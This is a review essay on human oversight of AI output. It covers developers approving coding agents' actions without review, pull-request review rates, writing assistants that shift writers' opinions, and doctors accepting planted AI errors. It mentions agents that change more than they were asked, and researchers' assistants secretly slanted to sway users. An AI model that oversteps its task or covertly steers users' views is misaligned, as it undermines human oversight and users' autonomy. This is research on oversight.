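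Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers therefore seem to interrupt mainly to keep the work on course. Interrupting may be a good substitute for approval prompts when the risk is an hour of wasted work, but a poor one when the agent could delete a database faster than a person can react.

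Watching an agent is harder than answering its prompts, because the user has to notice problems that nothing has flagged. Training did not make the students in Skitka's flight simulator study any better at noticing such problems.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent can access. This is some evidence against the view that experienced users have shifted their scrutiny to where it is more useful. But the survey didn't measure how often each person interrupts the agent, so that view could still be right.

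### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu's survey also suggests that carefully reviewing agents' code and carefully reviewing their actions are separate habits. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful code reviewers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

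The 61% figure includes any developer who was lax about at least one of seven types of action. Some of that laxness is harmless because many approvals are for routine steps. The figures for individual types are lower but perhaps more worrying. About 36% of respondents often let agents use the internet or connected tools without close review, and 21% often did the same when agents read passwords or other sensitive files.

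Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who compared code line by line before and after an agent changed it were more careful about several types of action, perhaps because they had something specific to look at or because they are careful people in general.

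Much of the problem may be the amount of work. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Most respondents said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Agents seem to have removed much of the typing and left people with a smaller but more tiring job, and skipping some checks is the easiest way to lighten it.

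These are all self-reports from a sample that Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site. The developers may have overstated how carefully they review code, since that is the more respectable activity, and been more candid about clicking through prompts.

### Who reviews an agent's pull requests

Researchers can use GitHub, where many projects keep their code, to study behaviour without relying on self-reports. When a developer or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, others can comment on it before someone merges it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents for fairly popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review.

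This high overall rate is not strong evidence of deference, because it comes mostly from projects that had no human-written pull requests in the dataset for comparison. Judging from the figures, about 74% of agents' pull requests in those projects went unreviewed, but these data can't show whether humans' pull requests would have been reviewed more often. In the projects that had pull requests by both, 29% of the agents' went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the humans'.

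Within the shared projects, the larger difference is in who did the reviewing. Of the pull requests that got a review, humans alone reviewed 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by people. The picture changes again when the unreviewed ones are included:

| Recorded review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| Humans and AI | 24% | 14% |
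| Humans only | 6% | 17% |

Together, the last two rows show that a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. Human reviewers more often shared the review with an AI when an agent had written the code.

About 26% of human comments on pull requests written by AI agents were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or instead of doing so. Duma and colleagues counted all human comments not addressed to a machine as human review, including a bare "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

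These records don't show whether anyone read the unreviewed code. A project's maintainer can read every line and merge it without leaving a comment, and the developer who used the agent may have checked the code before anyone else saw it. Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. If agents mostly made small, routine changes, their code should have needed less review. The records also don't show whether the reviews found any errors.

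Developers may also have quickly become more careful about checking agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the 14% that is usual for human-written ones.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that this conflicts with a study by Yu and colleagues, which followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if a project introduces a rule that a human has to look at every pull request, but each reviewer looks a little less closely every month. The share of unreviewed code would then fall even as the reviews got worse.

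The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal's data, 40% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 22% of human-written ones were examined only by their author. Agents' code gets more independent review than humans' code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. A person checking an agent's work is surely better placed to catch slips in the code than one checking their own. But a developer who gave the agent a mistaken instruction will probably not notice the same mistake in the code.

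People don't seem to rush once they start discussing an agent's code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on code written by AI than on code written by people. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or a need to repeat instructions to the agent. The data also exclude code that nobody commented on, because each conversation begins with a comment.

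Zhong and colleagues also looked at AI agents acting as reviewers. Projects adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The AI's suggestions may simply have been worse, but ignoring them was also easier, since the code was already written and adopting a suggestion meant changing it. With code completion, the easier option is to accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. A wish to save effort could lead the same developer to accept AI suggestions in one setting and ignore them in the other.

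### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard than human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by humans and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained after a review, 44% said they would block an AI pull request, compared with 19% for a human one.

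Respondents also said they relied on different evidence. For AI-written code, 55% said working through the critical cases in their heads could be enough to justify approval, compared with 29% for human-written code. They put less weight on test coverage for AI-written code, which is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests, because the same misunderstanding can then appear in both. For AI-written code, 29% said they would pause a review because it was unclear who was responsible for the code, compared with 15% for human-written code. When a colleague writes the code, a reviewer can ask why a line is there and expect the same person to fix it later.

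These answers are in tension with the other evidence. Most reviewers say they demand more from AI-written code, yet people take part in reviewing it about as often as they do with human-written code, and many say they can't keep up. This may be partly because respondents described what they do once they sit down to review, while the GitHub records also include cases where nobody reviewed the code. Respondents may also have described the standards they would like to keep, which was also a difficulty with Pyae's survey of chatbot users.

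Experiments that vary only the label on the code give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking when they knew that a language model had written the code. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on what the developers accepted, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

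Singh's result suggests that distrust does little to help a reviewer who can't follow the code. Respondents to Rahman's survey seem to have some sense of this, since they listed a limited amount of change among the things that made them more willing to trust an AI's pull request. Asking agents for smaller and simpler changes might therefore raise the catch rate more than reminding reviewers to be suspicious. However, Singh's developers judged single revisions, and the same may not hold for a pull request spanning dozens of files.

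## Writing assistants

Someone writing an email or an opinion piece can't test a suggestion the way a programmer can run code, because many different sentences would do. A suggestion can be true, grammatical and polite and still not be what the writer would have said, so checking it mostly means noticing that difference. When no suggestion is plainly wrong, experimenters usually can't measure how often people catch bad ones, so they measure how far people's texts and opinions move towards the assistant's.

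### Keystrokes and minutes

Predictive text offers the words most likely to follow what the writer has typed. Early systems offered one to three words, while Gmail and similar programs now show a longer continuation in grey. Programs with suggested replies offer a few short, complete answers to an incoming message, such as "Sounds good", which the user can pick with a tap. Someone who wants to refuse or raise a doubt may still have to type a reply, so the convenience can favour some answers over others.

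Suggestions that save keystrokes don't always save time, because people also have to read them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which auto-correction and word suggestions made people's typing performance worse. For someone who types 40 words a minute and reads 240, reading a suggestion takes a sixth as long as typing it, so suggestions save time only if the writer accepts more than one in six.

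In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured how much time AI suggestions saved writers. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Participants wrote one text about their favourite food, one about their favourite public figure, one about their favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose who would get suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

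Suggestions cut the average time per text by 99 seconds for the Indian writers and 71 seconds for the Americans. People saw about 46 suggestions per text and accepted 12% of them. They dismissed most of the others within half a second, probably without reading them properly. Excluding these quick dismissals, they accepted about 31%.

Less typing probably explains only part of the saving. The AI supplied roughly half of the text, and the typist in the example would take about 45 seconds to type half of a 60-word answer. The rest of the saving may well have come from spending less time working out what to say. The participants were also paid online workers with little at stake, and people may save less time on an email that matters to them.

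### A one-sided assistant

If an assistant saves people some of the work of deciding what to say, its opinions may end up in their writing. Jakesch and colleagues tested this by asking 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after a writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word with the Tab key. Another 500 people then judged what opinion each sentence expressed.

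Without an assistant, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. An assistant that favoured social media roughly doubled the odds that a sentence argued it was good, and a critical assistant did the same for sentences arguing it was bad.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The remaining quarter were mixed, usually with the writer starting the sentence and the assistant finishing it. About one person in four accepted nothing, while one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the assistant.

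The assistants also shifted participants' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Most participants did not notice the slant. Among those who shared it, 10% thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, and among those who disagreed with it, 30% did.

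Jakesch and colleagues compared quick and slow writers to find out whether people had accepted suggestions merely for convenience. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to +1 (it is good), the assistant shifted posts by 0.38 when people finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. The researchers concluded that convenience explained some of the influence but not all of it. But writing time is a rough measure. Someone who spends five minutes on a post can still accept a suggestion at every pause because it is easy, and people who write quickly may care less about the subject to begin with.

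### Accepting suggestions and reading them

The shift in the survey may have a simpler explanation, which is that reading several arguments for one side persuades people whether or not they are writing at the time. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues examined this in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

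In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, some wrote unaided, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided, a stronger effect than the list had. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its words.

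The list shows that the assistant did more than pass on information, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of accepting suggestions from the effect of reading them. People may have skimmed the list once, whereas suggestions keep appearing just as the writer is looking for something to say. The people who accepted no suggestions also chose not to, so they may differ from the rest. A cleaner test would show some randomly chosen writers the same suggestions without letting them accept any.

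If reading suggestions is enough to shift opinions, checking them carefully before accepting them can't fully protect a writer. Even someone who rejects every suggestion could come away with a different view.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence that people changed their minds, because the researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the other participants' views did not change.

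Participants' opinions shifted just as much when they were told about the bias, whether before writing or immediately afterwards. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings did reduce the bias people picked up from an AI in a classification task. This may be because people classifying an image can look at it again, while writers have no record of what they would have thought without the assistant.

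The later paper used newer models and different subjects, but it is not an independent replication because four of the 2023 paper's five authors also worked on it. Both studies used assistants that the researchers had deliberately slanted, and both measured opinions soon after the writing task. Dolan notes that nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

### Agreeing with a sentence

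Interviews suggest how a writer can stay alert and still be swayed by an AI assistant. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then showed each a replay and asked what they had been thinking. Many had begun with ideas of their own, such as a memory of making friends during the pandemic. Once suggestions appeared, they stopped looking for ideas and started judging the ones on the screen.

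Participants usually asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, or at least did not disagree. A suggestion can be biased without being false, so biased suggestions can pass this test. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could delete the text later.

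Participants accepted the suggestions partly to save effort. One said it was harder to come up with a sentence than to read one and decide whether to agree with it. Some also trusted the suggestions because they were fluent. One participant took the vocabulary and sentence structure as signs that the writer had researched the subject, and began to believe the suggestions. But others resisted. One noticed how positive the suggestions were and avoided them, and another typed fast enough to stop them from appearing.

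Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text taken directly from the assistant. Some of the association may run the other way, because the assistant builds on what the writer has already typed. For example, someone who has just mentioned loneliness is likely to see a suggestion about it.

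### Indian and American writers

In Agarwal's experiment, the assistant first suggested pizza or sushi as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. These suggestions leaned towards American habits, although no one had instructed the assistant to favour a side.

| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per text without AI | 278 | 232 |
| Seconds per text with AI | 180 | 161 |
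| Average acceptance rate per text | 25% | 19% |
| Share of text from AI | 53% | 42% |

The acceptance rates in the table are higher than the overall 12% because people who typed most of a text themselves saw many suggestions and accepted few. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) says that Gao and colleagues found a similar difference between Indian and American users.

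Agarwal and colleagues write in their abstract that Americans gained more efficiency from the AI, but the Indian writers saved slightly more time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim depends on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. This measure doesn't subtract how fast people write without help, so a fast typist who accepts one suggestion scores well even if the suggestion saved no time.

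The researchers also say that Indian writers had to modify suggestions more often than Americans did (in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4%). With 144 Indian and 116 American texts, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. The reported statistical significance comes from a test that treated 100 resamplings of the same data as new observations.

The evidence that styles converged is better. The researchers represented each text's content and style as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. AI moved Indians' writing toward unaided American writing more than it moved Americans' writing toward unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small. A simple classifier identified the writer's country for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those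 written with it. For the leave-request emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the change went beyond names of foods and festivals.

The number of comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 53 people who wrote without AI produced 2,784 pairs of Indian and American texts, and the statistical test treated every pair as independent.

Similarity scores can also mislead when texts differ in length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) examined 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Answers on technical sites scored as more alike on one common measure after ChatGPT appeared. When the researchers replaced each answer with a random one of the same length, the increase remained, so it was not evidence that people had begun to write alike. This criticism applies much less to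 Agarwal's experiment, where everyone wrote in the same period and the texts were of similar length.

None of the Indian writers ended up choosing the first celebrity the assistant suggested, so they rejected suggestions when they had a definite answer in mind. Their descriptions changed more. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with AI also mentioned lamps, but said more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The researchers picked these essays as illustrations, and some apparent changes in preference were tiny. For example, five of 36 Indian writers with AI chose Christmas, compared with three of 24 without it.

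### Critical thinking at work

Office workers write for colleagues and customers, so they may have more reason to check AI suggestions than paid study participants do. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Each gave three examples of tasks, which included writing, looking up information and getting advice. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 (59%) of the 936 examples the researchers kept.

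Participants in the survey answered "no" to a question about critical thinking for 41% of the examples they gave. People often cite this as showing that workers give no scrutiny to 40% of the tasks they do with AI, but the question didn't measure how often people checked the output. Participants counted setting a goal or improving a prompt as critical thinking, so someone could answer "yes" without checking anything. Someone who read a short email and found nothing wrong with it could also answer "no". The researchers asked for examples of different kinds of task, so the 41% is not an estimate for all the work people do with AI.

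Of the 319 participants, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI as a reason for not thinking critically, 55 said the task was trivial, 44 lacked time and 58 found the output hard to inspect, for instance because they didn't know the subject. A salesperson with a daily quota said there was little opportunity to think about the result. Someone writing marketing copy left the checking to colleagues, which is reasonable if the colleagues do it. But a pharmacist double-checked a document for a professional review because a mistake could have led to suspension. As in the calculation of when checking is worthwhile, people had more reason to check when a mistake would hurt them personally.

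Participants who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in its ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting any. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. These are correlations between the same people's answers in one survey, and nobody checked whether the AI's output was correct. Participants who were confident in the AI may have been complacent, or they may have known from experience that it handled the task well.

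The survey also suggests that AI reduces the effort of some kinds of thinking more than others. Participants reported less effort in understanding and organising information in 79% of the relevant examples, but less effort in evaluating it in only 55%. In about 16%, they reported that evaluation took more effort than it would have without AI.

### Borrowing a good phrase

One could object that adopting a good phrase is not a loss of judgement, since writers have long borrowed wording and choosing a sentence is also a decision. Lee and colleagues similarly say that people who leave AI text unedited may have done so after careful thought.

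*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) offers good evidence for the objection. Writers gave their opinion in a paragraph, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Because they had already written their own paragraph, choosing the AI version saved them little effort.

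However, these writers could compare the AI's text with a finished version of their own, which people using autocomplete usually can't do. The objection seems right when a writer knows what to say and takes only the wording from the AI. It is less convincing when the suggestion also supplies the point. The person who meant to write about the benefits of social media, for example, agreed with every sentence but ended up writing about fake news.

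The objection also covers only one writer at a time. An Indian participant in Agarwal's experiment, writing with AI help, described loving biryani for its "rich flavors and spices". The phrase is accurate, and the writer may have been happy with it. Another participant, writing without AI, described cooking biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney. If many people accept the general phrase, readers lose details like these, even though no single writer has made a mistake.

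## Medical diagnosis with planted errors

Because a diagnosis can be plainly wrong, researchers can plant errors in medical suggestions and count how often doctors accept them. In most of these experiments, doctors do much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but only a few experiments also measure how doctors do with no advice.

### Mammograms with a supposed AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggested grades were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

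| Radiologists | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns of the table come from radiologists who had AI suggestions, so the table doesn't show how far AI lowered their accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that they did not measure performance without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

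How often the AI must be right to help inexperienced readers overall depends on the missing figure, their accuracy without it. If they would have graded 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 50 points and right ones raised it by only 10, so the AI would have to be right about 84% of the time to help. If they would have graded only 50% correctly, wrong suggestions hurt about as much as right ones helped, and an AI that was right half the time would have left their accuracy about the same.

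The inexperienced readers were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Their false rejection rate was about 20%, since anyone who chose a wrong grade after a right suggestion must have rejected it. When the suggestion was wrong, they reached the right grade on about 20% of mammograms, though their catch rate may have been higher because a reader can reject one wrong grade and choose another. By rough arithmetic, they graded about 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly, and accepting every suggestion would have given them 70%. The very experienced readers graded about 71% correctly.

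### Readers who also worked without AI

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Judging by these numbers, each group had only three readers, so one unusually trusting person could account for much of the difference between groups.

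AI advice can also be wrong because it omits a warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

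The researchers also tracked the readers' eye movements. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers spent less time looking at the cancers that the AI had missed. This is unusually direct evidence of reduced scrutiny, which researchers can usually only infer from the final answer.

How hard the advice is to check probably matters too. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify, as one would expect if doctors weigh the effort of checking. They also cite a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided.

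### Twenty hours of AI training

In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested reducing users' overreliance on AI by teaching them how a system reaches its outputs, showing them how probable each output is, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with errors planted in three of the six cases.

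Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

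These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases with flawed advice, the adjusted differences in those cases were about twice as large, at roughly 28 and 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors may not have seen the errors.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison, so the trial doesn't show that the training was useless. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, since training reduced but did not eliminate commission errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

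A course about AI can teach doctors that language models invent plausible diagnoses, but they still need to know enough medicine to recognise an invented one. Beck's participants had a similar problem with the emissions rules.

### Medical experience

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years of training with ten more advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Both groups read text reports of 15 fictional cases, which ChatGPT wrote and two specialists checked. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with the specialists' view or pointed to the wrong level of risk. The two versions of the estimate differed by at least 33 percentage points.

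Each case appeared with a good estimate for some residents and a bad one for others, so the bad estimates did not fall on harder cases. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, 77.3% of the time with good estimates and 45.3% with bad ones. The rates for advanced residents barely differed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

The cancers were the most worrying cases. Early-stage residents recommended the right step for 92% of them when the AI's estimate was good, but for only 48% when it was bad. Yet even with a good estimate, these residents put only 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group. Someone who can't grade a case has little basis for questioning the AI's estimate, so relying on it may be sensible.

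The two groups also differed in how well they noticed bad estimates. Advanced residents gave the good estimates a median confidence rating of 5 out of 5 and the bad ones a 1. Early-stage residents gave the good estimates a 4 and the bad ones a 3, so they had some doubts about the bad estimates, but they often followed them anyway.

The advanced residents' results look much better than those of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The difference may come from the task. A resident given the scan's findings in a written report can see that a very low risk estimate doesn't fit, if they know what the findings mean. A radiologist looking at an image has to find the abnormality first, and a suggestion that is off by one grade may not look obviously wrong. Experience probably helps doctors catch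 AI errors most when the evidence against the suggestion is easy to see.

That protection may also weaken as doctors use AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before AI became routine at their centres, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study simply compared the two periods, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, doctors who have used AI for a while will be less able to catch its mistakes.

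### Estimating tumour cells against a countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells among the cells in an image, which helps determine whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, did so again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors of its own on the rest, so none were planted.

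AI made the experts more accurate on average. Without the ten-second countdown, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with AI. With the countdown, they were off by 15.3 and 12.2 points, so experts who used AI under time pressure were still more accurate than experts who worked alone with no time limit. However, everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

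The researchers also recorded whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI ended up on the wrong side along with it. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong without the AI followed it to the correct side. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average but did not improve this yes-or-no judgement. The difference between 38 and 29 is too small to show that it made the judgement worse.

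The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. Some of the reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 26% one week could easily say 24% two weeks later, and no group assessed the images twice without AI, so it's unclear how often this happens.

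Time pressure did not change how often these reversals occurred, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and the researchers conclude that time pressure made the harm more severe. But the errors varied widely, and with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

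There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI. The experts' reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (*p* = 0.017), on a 0-to-1 scale much like the weight of advice. Hurried people in Swaroop's alien-doctor experiment also relied more on advice that was already on the screen.

The researchers call this pull towards the AI's estimate *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has just seen. Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate can be reasonable, because if two estimates are about equally good and their errors are independent, their average is usually better than either. The problem is that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

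More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by about 0.06 on the same scale with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Relying on the AI less would protect them from bad estimates, but it could also lead them to ignore good ones.

### When the advice is better than the doctor

Doctors can make mistakes by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through written cases with their usual resources, and randomly gave some of them GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 may have written poor prompts or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial did not establish which.

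A later experiment was more encouraging. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. The doctors answered four questions and could revise each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among the half who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among the half who saw a Black woman.

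These doctors had already worked out their own answers, so they probably changed them because the advice, which was mostly good, convinced them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement.

### From test cases to patients

Planted errors were very common in these experiments. Dratsch's supposed AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial came with flawed advice. Sánchez notes that the 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Because of the prevalence effect, doctors in a clinic may catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did, but they will usually have far fewer errors to catch.

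Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who get so many false alerts may learn to ignore the correct ones too.

Test cases also leave out much of what doctors do to check a diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases and structured tasks. A doctor reading such a case can't examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see what happens. In a hospital, a second reader or a biopsy might reveal the mistake before it harmed anyone. But hospital doctors also have interruptions and a queue of patients,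 and a ten-second countdown reproduces those conditions only crudely.

The stakes were also low because no patient's health depended on the answers, so *L* was close to zero in the inequality for when a check is worthwhile. Doctors have more reason to check when they could face a patient's family, or a legal claim over their duty to oversee the AI.

For these reasons, planted errors can show how doctors respond to wrong advice, but not whether using a particular AI harms patients overall. The best evidence on that comes from trials in real clinics. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. Screening improved in these ways even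 though the radiologists probably accepted some wrong suggestions.

### Deference with and without a time saving

In most of the experiments with planted errors, doctors had little to gain by accepting a suggestion. Dratsch's radiologists had to enter a grade whether or not they agreed with the AI, and the residents had to fill in the same form. Both groups of Pakistani doctors had 75 minutes. That trial's registration on Veeva mentions pressure for efficiency and fatigue during long shifts as possible causes of automation bias, but the trial did not vary either. Even in the 2024 trial of GPT-4, doctors with the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes as not statistically significant.

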